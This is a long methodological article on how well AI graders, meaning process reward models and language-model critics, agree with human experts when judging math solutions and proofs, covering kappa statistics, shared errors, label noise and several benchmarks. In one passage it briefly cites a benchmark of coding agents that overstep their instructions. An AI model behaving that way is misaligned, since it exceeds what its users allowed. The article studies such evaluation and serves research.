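The usual verbal labels can make a switch from kappa to AC1 look like an improvement. Landis and Koch called a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they admitted the boundaries were arbitrary. By those labels, the grader in the example would go from moderate under kappa to almost perfect under AC1, even though no verdict had changed. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*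 advises against applying the labels to AC1.

A low kappa can also reflect a real lack of agreement about errors. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, reports that one model judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds. It attributes such values largely to the rarity of the violations. But if an expert and a grader each flag 10 steps out of 1,000 and never flag the same one, their raw agreement is 98% and their kappa is −0.01. The low kappa is reasonable in this case because they have not agreed on any errors.

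Calculating agreement separately for each verdict makes this easier to see. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes examiners whose agreement was 94% on the common verdict and 22% on the rare one. In the example, agreement is 96% on valid steps and 50% on wrong ones. The simplest remedy is for researchers to publish the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

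### Detecting an error, locating it and explaining it

Besides choosing a formula, researchers have to decide what counts as the same verdict. A grader can detect that a solution contains an error without locating it, and can locate it without knowing what is wrong. In the cosine solution from ProcessBench, the first error is in step 2, which leaves out a minus sign. A grader that flags only step 3 has detected an error but put it in the wrong place. One that flags step 2 because "180 − 208 is not −28" has found the right step, but its reason is false.

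Detection is the most lenient test. If a solution's only error is in step 2 and the grader flags only step 5, the grader gets full credit for rejecting the solution, even though it missed the error and flagged a valid step. GPT-5's results on Hard2Verify suggest how much this can matter. Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 90% for deciding whether a solution has any wrong step and 71% for naming the first one. They used a different prompt for each task, which may account for some of the gap.

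Chance-level balanced accuracy is also lower when a grader must locate an error rather than just detect one. A grader that answers "no error" half the time and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random would be right on 50% of the correct solutions and about 6% of the flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 28%. A score of 45% is therefore well above chance for locating errors, but below the 50% that random guessing gets for detecting them.

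*MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark of solutions to grade-school math problems, requires a grader to judge whether each solution is correct, identify the first wrong step, and explain the error. The explanation counts only if the first two answers are right. The overall score is a weighted sum of the three results, so two graders with the same score may have different strengths. *MR-GSM8K* allows either a person or a model to decide whether the grader's explanation matches the expert's, but a model's decisions would also need checking against experts.

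A grader may also agree with an expert on the reason for an error but not on its severity. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), an expert and a model judge assessed written plans for solving programming problems. Among the plans that the expert called incorrect, the judge gave the same reason for 71% but the same severity for only 43% (three out of seven). With so few plans, this is only a hint, but it shows why a single agreement figure for "errors" can be misleading.

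### Average scores and single solutions

Some studies compare average scores instead of individual verdicts. An AI grader and human experts each mark many solutions by each of several models, and the study calculates the correlation between the grader's average marks for the models and the experts' averages. A high correlation means that the grader puts the models in a similar order to the experts, with similar relative gaps between them, but the grader can still be wrong about many of the solutions.

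An equation that Collot and colleagues use for a different purpose shows why. If a share x of a model's solutions is valid, the grader will on average accept a share

y = Vx + (1 − W)(1 − x).

Suppose the grader judges whole solutions with the same accuracies as before, 97.8% on valid ones and 40% on invalid ones. Three models write valid solutions 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and the grader accepts about 68%, 79% and 90% of their work. The acceptance rate rises linearly with the true rate, so the correlation between them is 1. But on the weakest model's solutions, the grader agrees with the experts only 52% of the time.

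Correlation also does not depend on the size of the grader's marks. In this example, each 30-point difference between models has shrunk to about 11 points. A grader that gave every solution two marks too many would have a perfect correlation as well.

Averaging over a limited number of solutions cancels much of the noise, but not all of it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between experts and its ProofAutoGrader on averages over 30 problems, but still recommends that humans check individual grades.

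The same thing happens when marks are added up within an exam. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) measured the correlation between AI and human marks on two computer-science exams. In all 74 grading runs that allowed the comparison, the correlation was higher for students' total marks than for the question with the lowest correlation. The median gap was 0.20 on one exam and 0.12 on the other. Comparing totals with the lowest-correlation question exaggerates the effect somewhat, but a researcher who saw only the totals would not know the grader was weak on that question.

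### Comparing a grader with an expert fairly

An AI grader's agreement with experts is hard to judge without knowing how much experts agree with one another. Many studies report the grader's agreement with expert consensus alongside the agreement between two individual experts. This favors the grader, because consensus labels usually contain fewer mistakes than one expert's labels.

To see how large the advantage can be, suppose that three experts and a grader all judge steps correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. The majority of three experts is right 97.2% of the time, so the grader agrees with it 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 88% of the time. An expert who is one of the three does better still, because that expert's own vote helps to decide the majority:

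| Comparison (everyone is 90% accurate) | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 82% |
| Grader with the majority of three experts | 88% |
| Expert with a majority that includes that expert | 91% |

The grader looks better than an expert in the first comparison and worse in the last, although they are equally accurate.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents work together, had four experts label 100 conversations between agents. One label was for whether the agents' claims had a basis in the information they had been given. The experts' agreement with one another on this label was 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, while a model judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 with the experts' majority. Sun and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to majority voting, which evens out differences between individual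 experts' thresholds. The judge's kappa with the majority is not always higher, though. On another label it was 0.51, and the experts' kappa with one another was 0.57.

A fairer approach is to compare a model's agreement with one person to the agreement between two people on the same items. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI models, had two people label each of 90 responses and compared a model judge with each person separately. The judge's kappa with a person was 0.71, and the kappa between two people was 0.76. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, also made sure the human coders and the models had the same information. They did not discuss difficult texts while labelling them, because that would have given the human coders shared interpretations that the models lacked. ProcessBench does not meet this standard,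 because its experts had reference solutions and its critics did not.

Another fair method is to leave out one expert at a time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares both the grader and the excluded person with the remaining annotators. For each item, it calculates the share of those annotators who agree with the grader and the share who agree with the excluded person, then counts how often the grader's share is at least as high.

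*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) uses both approaches in a study where people and a model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56% of the time. When one person was left out, the model matched the others at least as often as that person did in 84% of comparisons. The second result is better evidence that the model was as good as a typical participant, though the 84% includes ties.

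The choice of reference can also lower a grader's measured agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Agreement can be turned into an estimate of how often each side is wrong, if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each item is either valid or invalid, one rater is wrong with probability p and the other with probability q. Both are right with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) and both are wrong with probability pq. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts must match, so

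agreement = (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq.

In first-error location, two raters can both be wrong and still name different steps, so the formula would overstate their agreement.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, found that two human judges agreed on 90.4% of proofs and that the best grader agreed with human labels on 90.8%. If all the human judges have the same error rate, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which simplifies to p² − p + 0.048 = 0. The solution below one half is p = 5.1%. Putting this value into the formula for the grader gives

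q = (1 − 0.908 − p) ÷ (1 − 2p) = 4.6%.

On these assumptions, the grader and a human judge are about equally accurate, with error rates near 5%.

The estimate depends on errors being spread evenly over the proofs. Suppose instead that judges are never wrong on four-fifths of the proofs and are wrong 40% of the time on the rest, the hard proofs. Two judges would disagree on 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the hard proofs, which is 9.6% of all proofs. Their agreement would again be 90.4%, but each judge's overall error rate would be 8%. The votes in ProcessBench suggest that experts' disagreements cluster like this.

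### Errors that graders and experts share

The larger problem is that a grader and an expert may make the same mistakes. If both are wrong on a share s of the items, they disagree only on the items that exactly one of them gets wrong:

disagreement = p + q − 2s.

Agreement can therefore stay the same while both error rates rise, as long as the extra mistakes are shared. The following table shows what the same two percentages would mean at different levels of sharing, if human judges share as many errors with the grader as with one another:

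| Share of proofs that both get wrong | Human judge's error rate | Grader's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.25% (independent errors) | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 24.8% | 24.4% |

Even if we knew that human judges were wrong on exactly 5.1% of proofs, the grader's error rate could be anywhere from 4.1% to 14.3% when it agrees with them on 90.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a grader's measured accuracy for known human error rates, but the correction again requires that the grader's errors be independent of the humans' errors, given the true verdict.

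Language models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, with stronger correlations among the most accurate ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer.

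There is less direct evidence about errors that models share with human experts. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed most on the texts that also divided human coders, but attributed this to ambiguity in the texts and coding rules. Shared errors could also come from training, since a PRM that learns from human labels may learn the labellers' mistakes. In the Open Proof Corpus, human judges gave many of their verdicts after reading a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in o4-mini's agreement with the judges after introducing these lists. This is some evidence that the lists didn't sway the judges, but the judges and the model could have been missing the same errors even before the lists were introduced.

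When graders make the same error, it counts as agreement, just as a shared correct verdict does, so collecting more agreement data cannot show how many errors they share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes among model judges. For mathematical reasoning, such a set could include computer-checked proofs and solutions in which researchers have planted errors.

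## Testing whether graders find the same wrong step as experts

For a flawed solution in ProcessBench, a grader gets credit only if it names the exact step in the experts' label. Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs and critics this way in late 2024. The scores below are balanced F1, and the last column averages the four sets of problems:

| Grader | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
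|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Unlike GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-mini reasons at length before it answers. It beat GPT-4o by 14 points on grade-school problems and by 29 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues think critics do better than PRMs because critics can reason about a step before judging it.

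The weakest critics failed in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.1 because it reported an error in more than 93% of the correct solutions in every set. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which averaged 6.7, accepted at least 98% of correct solutions but located fewer than 8% of the errors.

### How a single expert would score

The experts' votes make it possible to put a human score on the same scale. Take the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and pick one of the first three experts at random:

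1. For 47.8% of these solutions, the first three experts agreed, so the chosen expert matches the label.
2. For 25.6%, it took a fourth expert to settle the label. Two of the first three had given it, so the chance of a match is two-thirds.
3. For 26.6%, it took a fifth expert. One or two of the first three had given the label, so the chance is between one-third and two-thirds.

The expert therefore matches the label on 74% to 83% of the flawed solutions. The same calculation gives 91% to 93% for the correct ones, which makes the balanced F1 82 to 88. Repeating this for the other sets gives:

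| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 91–94 | 88–92 | 84–89 | 82–88 | 86–91 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

On all four sets, o1-mini matched the experts' consensus about as well as a single expert did. If anything, the comparison favors the expert, who helped set the label and had a reference solution. It also leaves out solutions the experts never agreed on. Most of the other graders in the first table were well below the expert range.

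### How PRMs get their training labels

To train a PRM, developers collect solutions, split them into steps and label each step. The PRM learns to predict each label from the problem and the steps so far, so it also learns any consistent mistakes in the labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of making labels. The paper comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which also built ProcessBench.

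- Human labels come from PRM800K, which supplied about 264,000 examples after the team removed problems that also appear in the test set.
- Monte Carlo labels come from eight continuations of the solution from each step. A soft label is the share of continuations with the right answer. A hard label calls the step good if at least one continuation gets there.
- Model-judge labels come from a large language model that reads the solution and gives a verdict on each step. The team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.
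- Consensus labels combine the two automatic methods. The team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge placed the first error at the same step.

Monte Carlo labels are attractive because they need no human reader, only problems with known answers. But they measure whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, which it sometimes can even when the step is wrong.

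### A wrong step with a good label

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A solution correctly factors 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481, but then claims that 481 is prime and answers 3 + 481 = 484. In fact, 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40.

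Suppose a model writes eight continuations from the false claim. Six of them check 481, notice that 13 divides it, and answer 40. The other two accept the claim and answer 484. (These counts are invented.) The soft label for the false claim is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the hard label is "good", even if the developer requires most of the continuations to succeed. The six continuations reached the right answer by rejecting the claim, yet their success raises the claim's soft label. When Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on ordinary Monte Carlo labels, it scored this false claim 88.9 out of 100.

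A grader can also make the opposite mistake, giving a valid step a low score when the model fails later. In another of their examples, a solution correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the same PRM gives that step only 40.3.

Which mistake is more common depends on the difficulty of the problem. If each continuation independently has a chance r of reaching the right answer, the probability that at least one of eight does so is 1 − (1 − r)⁸:

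| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Chance that the hard label is "good" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

The same formula applies to valid and wrong steps. A capable model recovers from many errors on an easy problem, so wrong steps get good labels. On a hard problem, it may succeed only 5% of the time even from a valid step, in which case two-thirds of those valid steps get bad labels.

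A continuation can also reach the right answer without correcting the error. This probably happens often on hard problems, since 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers in ProcessBench contain a wrong step. If just one of eight continuations reaches the right answer this way, the wrong step still gets a good hard label.

Xie and colleagues also compared Monte Carlo labels from seven models with human labels on part of PRM800K. Depending on the model, between 61% and 67% of the labels matched the human verdict. Larger models did not match it more often. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while one with 1.5 billion, specialised in mathematics, reached 67%. This makes sense if stronger models also recover from more errors.

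### What the Qwen team's study changed

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from different sources, starting each time from the same language model. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench and on best-of-8, a more common test in which a PRM picks one of eight solutions to each problem and succeeds if that solution has the right final answer.

| Training labels | Examples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
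|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, the team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, the team's data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows are the most directly comparable because they use the same solutions with different labels. The human labels in PRM800K gave the best ProcessBench average with the fewest examples, but PRM800K also contains different problems and solutions, which could explain part of the advantage. All of its problems come from MATH, yet the PRM trained on it still did best on Omni-MATH.

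Monte Carlo labels worked well on grade-school problems and badly on olympiad ones. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels flagged errors in 46% of the correct solutions, as one would expect if valid steps in hard problems are often mislabeled. By contrast, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors.

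Best-of-8 almost reverses the order, with the team's Monte Carlo labels first and human labels third. The test counts a flawed solution as a success if its answer is right. The differences are small, and none of the four PRMs did better than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report imply that the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 19 of them (4%), while the PRM trained on human labels located it in 174 (33%). On the MATH problems, the Math-Shepherd PRM located 21% of the errors in solutions with wrong answers but only 10% of those in solutions with right answers. It seems to have learned partly to judge the answer. The team found another sign of this in four PRMs from other developers. In more than 40% of solutions,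 these PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer.

The team's remedy was to keep only the examples with consensus labels, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the full set with model-judge labels. The team then filtered a larger collection from 3 million examples down to 1.5 million and trained two PRMs on it. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3. The larger one also located the error in 342 of the 521 solutions with right answers (66%).

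The filter helps because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. In the example with 481, the Monte Carlo label is "good", but a judge that tries the division would call the step wrong, so the filter would remove the whole solution from the training data. Errors that both methods miss stay in. The filter probably also removes many of the solutions that are hardest to judge, much as the voting rule did in ProcessBench.

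Stricter Monte Carlo labels were no substitute for the filter. As Zhang and colleagues raised the number of successful continuations needed for a good label from one in eight to seven in eight, the PRMs got worse, probably because a stricter rule marks more of the valid steps as bad. Soft labels did about as well as hard labels before filtering and clearly worse afterwards.

### Repairing labels without human readers

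Xie and colleagues try to fix Monte Carlo labels in two stages. In the first, a language model reads every continuation that reached the right answer and checks whether it got there by correcting the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure. In the example with 481, all six successes would become failures and the label would change from good to bad.

The second stage uses the PRM's own scores to correct the labels further. After training on the corrected labels from the first stage, the PRM scores every step again. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and the researchers train the PRM again. They repeat this three times, lowering the limit each time. The method could reinforce a PRM's confident mistakes, so it depends on the first stage leaving most of the labels right.

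With ordinary Monte Carlo labels, the PRM averaged 30.4 on ProcessBench. The first stage raised the average to 44.3 and the second to 57.4. The PRM's score for the false claim about 481 fell from 88.9 to 42.6 and then to 35.8. The final ProcessBench average is close to the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels, but well below the 73.5 that the Qwen team reached with consensus labels and a PRM of the same size. Xie and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their smaller training set of 128,000 solutions. Their labels may also limit the score, since the labels matched human verdicts on only 67% to 71% of steps after the first stage.

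*The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM only on whether each final answer is right, without using continuations. The PRM estimates the probability that each prefix of a solution contains an error. The prediction for the whole solution is an average of these probabilities that gives more weight to the higher ones. For example, if four prefixes have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the method's standard setting gives 0.65, while a plain average would give 0.5. PRMs trained with the maximum instead, which would fit the idea of a weakest link more directly, learned to judge only the complete solution.

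This method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 to 38.1 for five earlier methods that started from the same language model. The researchers used the benchmark's MATH problems to choose a setting, which may have raised the score a little. They also reduced PRM800K's human labels to whether each solution contains a wrong step. A PRM trained on these reduced labels did nearly as well as one trained on every step label. This suggests that a PRM can learn to locate errors without being shown where they are, as long as it has reliable information about which solutions contain errors, which final answers don't provide on hard problems.

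Other work from 2026 reports mixed results. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM on a language model's judgments, without step labels, and beats a prompted judge by 8 to 14 points on the four ProcessBench sets. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces Monte Carlo rewards with a measure that favours steps leading towards the known answer, and also reports higher scores on all four sets. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports very low scores for a PRM trained on automatic labels and concludes that step annotations remain especially important for finding errors.

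### ProcessBench scores in 2026

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested newer models on ProcessBench for comparison with their own benchmark, which covers science and logic. They ran several critics both with and without extended reasoning before the verdict:

| Critic | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
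| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |

The best of these scores is below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024, but this is not good evidence that critics have become worse at mathematics. Part of the difference may come from the test procedure. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 in the original study, which took a majority vote over eight attempts, and 52.6 in this one, which averaged three runs. Voting would not explain o1-mini's higher score, though, because o1-mini had only one attempt per solution in the original study. The labels also limit how much a better critic can gain. A single expert would score 86 to 91, and to score much higher, a critic would have to side with the majority on solutions that divided the experts. A very capable critic might also lose points for pointing out real gaps that the majority let pass.

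PRM scores on this benchmark have also changed little since early 2025. Of the 13 PRMs that Sun and colleagues tested, the Qwen team's large one was still the best, at 78.3. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model in *GPRM* and describe it as beating strong baselines, but their table leaves out the 78.3. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 74.3, so PRMs may have improved more by getting smaller than by getting more accurate.

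Unlike most PRMs, GPRM judges each step after reading the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. It writes an analysis before giving its verdict. In one of the team's tests, the model put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them. Later steps can show how the solution uses a claim, and experts can read them too.

### The design of Hard2Verify

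ProcessBench uses solutions by older models, and most of its problems have a short final answer. For Hard2Verify (October 2025), Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote step-by-step solutions. The researchers removed unsuitable solutions and kept 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Of the 200 solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof.

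Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Under the benchmark's strict rule, which also rejects steps that rely on an earlier error, they marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. Grading a solution took an average of 90 minutes, and reviewing it took 63. They had official solutions and could consult the internet, mathematical software and language models, so some of their labels may repeat a model's mistakes.

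Each solution went through one round of annotation and three rounds of review. Pandit and colleagues call these reviews independent agreement checks, but they don't report having two experts label any solutions separately, or how often the experts agreed. Review can correct mistakes, but without an agreement rate we can't work out what a single expert would score, which we can do for ProcessBench.

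### Single steps and first errors

Pandit and colleagues tested graders in three ways. The graders had to judge every step, decide whether the solution contained any error at all, and name the first error. For critics, they obtained the first error both by asking for it directly and by taking the first step that the critic rejected when judging every step. All of these scores are balanced F1:

| Grader | Every step | Any error | First error, asked directly | First error, from step verdicts |
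|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| o3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

The rule about steps that rely on an error helps explain why graders do better at judging single steps than at locating the first error. Suppose a solution has steps 0 to 8, and experts place the first error at step 4 and reject everything after it. A grader that rejects only steps 5 to 8 agrees with the experts on eight of the nine steps and catches four of the five wrong ones. But it gets no credit for locating the first error, because it placed it at step 5.

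GPT-5 rejected most of the flawed solutions, but the first step it rejected was often different from the experts'. The published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions are flawed and 42 are entirely correct. When GPT-5 judged every step, it rejected 148 of the flawed solutions and accepted the other 10. Its first rejected step matched the experts' in 107 of those 148 solutions and differed in 41.

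Some of these 41 cases could be disagreements about where to record an error rather than about the mathematics. If a proof leaves out a whole case, annotators are instructed to mark the last step as wrong, because no step contains the missing text. The critics' prompts don't include this rule, so a critic might reasonably flag the step where the proof splits into cases. GPT-5 could also have noticed something the experts missed, or wrongly flagged a valid step before the real error. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

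Asking critics for a verdict on each step raised the first-error score for 12 of the 23 and lowered it for the other 11. Most of the stronger critics improved, perhaps because they had to examine each step more closely. Among the rest, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Small differences don't mean much because there are only 42 correct solutions, so each one changes a critic's accuracy on them by 2.4 percentage points.

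### Why the best PRM did so badly

The Qwen team's large PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify it scored only 37.3 for finding the first error and 35.5 for judging single steps. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the solutions to choose thresholds for the PRMs, and this PRM's percentages imply that it was scored on 100 solutions, only 18 of them correct. That small sample makes the exact score uncertain, but the drop is much too large to be explained by sampling error. The PRM found the first error in 23 of the 82 flawed solutions, so its balanced F1 would have stayed below 45 even if it had accepted every correct solution.

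Several things changed at once between the two benchmarks: the problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the annotators were strict about claims without enough support. The PRM's training may also explain part of the drop. Monte Carlo labels require a final answer that a program can check, and most proofs don't have one, so the PRM probably had little training on this kind of reasoning. Some general-purpose critics' scores fell even further. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct went from 58.0 to 2.5 because it identified the right step in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

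Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as far below random guessing, which they set at 50%. That is a reasonable baseline for a yes-or-no verdict, but it is much too high for naming one step among about nine. Answering "no error" half the time and otherwise picking a step at random would give a balanced F1 of only about 10. For solutions with n steps, the best possible mix of "no error" answers and random picks gives

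2 ÷ (1 + √n)²,

which is about 12 for the average of 9.3 steps. A score of 37.3 is poor, but it is about three times what guessing would achieve. The graders near or below the level of guessing are Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two small PRMs from the company Skywork, which scored 8.4 and 7.5.

### Longer reasoning and majority voting

Pandit and colleagues gave critics more computing time to judge every step, either by letting them reason for longer or by running them several times and taking a majority vote. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the score of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of gpt-oss-20B, a smaller model in the same family, from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% relative to its low-effort score. The ProcessBench results from 2026 were similar, with large gains for small models and only about one point for Gemini-3.8-flash, which was already close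 to the expert range.

For the voting test, the researchers collected 32 sets of verdicts per solution from gpt-oss-20B at low effort and took majority votes over samples of 4 to 16 of them. Voting made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that critics need time to work through the steps in order, and that combining several rushed readings can't replace this.

Majority voting over repeated attempts makes a critic more consistent, but it also hides errors that the critic flags only occasionally. If a critic flags a particular error in 70% of its attempts, a majority of 15 independent attempts will catch it 95% of the time. If it flags the error in only 30% of attempts, the majority will catch it 5% of the time.

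Voting looks more useful in the ProcessBench results. Zheng and colleagues compared a majority vote over eight attempts with a single attempt in which the model always chose its most likely next word. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 with voting and 49.1 without. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gained about three points each, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost four. Voting may not explain all of QwQ's gain, because the model also chose words with some randomness in the eight attempts, which may suit a reasoning model better than always taking the most likely word.

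## Testing verdicts on whole proofs

A proof is valid only if every step is valid and no necessary step is missing, so an expert who accepts a proof has in effect accepted every step. Verdicts on whole proofs are also quicker to collect than step labels. The annotators of Hard2Verify spent over 500 hours on 200 solutions, while 13 judges graded more than 5,000 proofs in four weeks for the Open Proof Corpus.

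A low rate of disagreement about individual steps can produce a much higher rate of disagreement about whole proofs. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of valid steps, each independently, and rejects any proof with a flagged step. It will reject 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of valid ten-step proofs and 33% of valid twenty-step proofs.

A whole-proof verdict also doesn't show why a proof was rejected, so an expert and a grader can agree while objecting to different steps. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, give some idea of how often this happens. They had GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, describe the error in each of 140 flawed proofs with the help of a correct proof and a marking scheme. When two small open models then looked for errors in these proofs, about 85% of the errors they reported matched the description. Some of the other rejections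 may still have been sound, since a flawed proof can contain several errors and the descriptions came from a model.

### The Open Proof Corpus

Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, about 84% of them at high-school level and the rest at undergraduate level. Thirteen judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why, using the official solution if there was one. 43% of the proofs were correct.

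The judges worked from written guidelines on which omissions, and how many slips, a correct proof could contain. Four judges tried the guidelines on about 300 proofs before the main work began, and the team then revised the guidelines. Judges could decline a proof they didn't feel able to grade, and they marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. For most of the work they saw o4-mini's lists of possible problems, which they said made them faster and better at finding errors.

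Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. The earlier estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time comes from this figure. If each judge accepted 43% of these proofs, they would agree on 51% by chance, so their kappa would be about 0.80. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error. By contrast, most of the mathematicians whom Inglis and colleagues studied kept their verdict after hearing an objection to it. The judges' guidelines may explain the difference, because they specified in advance how much a proof could leave out, which mathematicians tend to disagree about.

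Dekoninck and colleagues then tested models on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct. The table shows how often some of the models agreed with the human label:

| Grader | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 71.3% |
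| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, which is better than GPT-4.1 did.

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs as well as people do. Their comparison is fair in one important way, because most labels came from a single judge and so both GPT-5's score and the human score mainly measure agreement with one person. But the human score comes from a different sample, made up of all the proofs that two judges graded. About a third of the proofs in the trial phase had two judges, so perhaps a fifth of this sample dates from before the guidelines were final, which could have lowered human agreement. The test set is also small enough that GPT-5's score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish GPT-5 from the human judges or from Grok 4.

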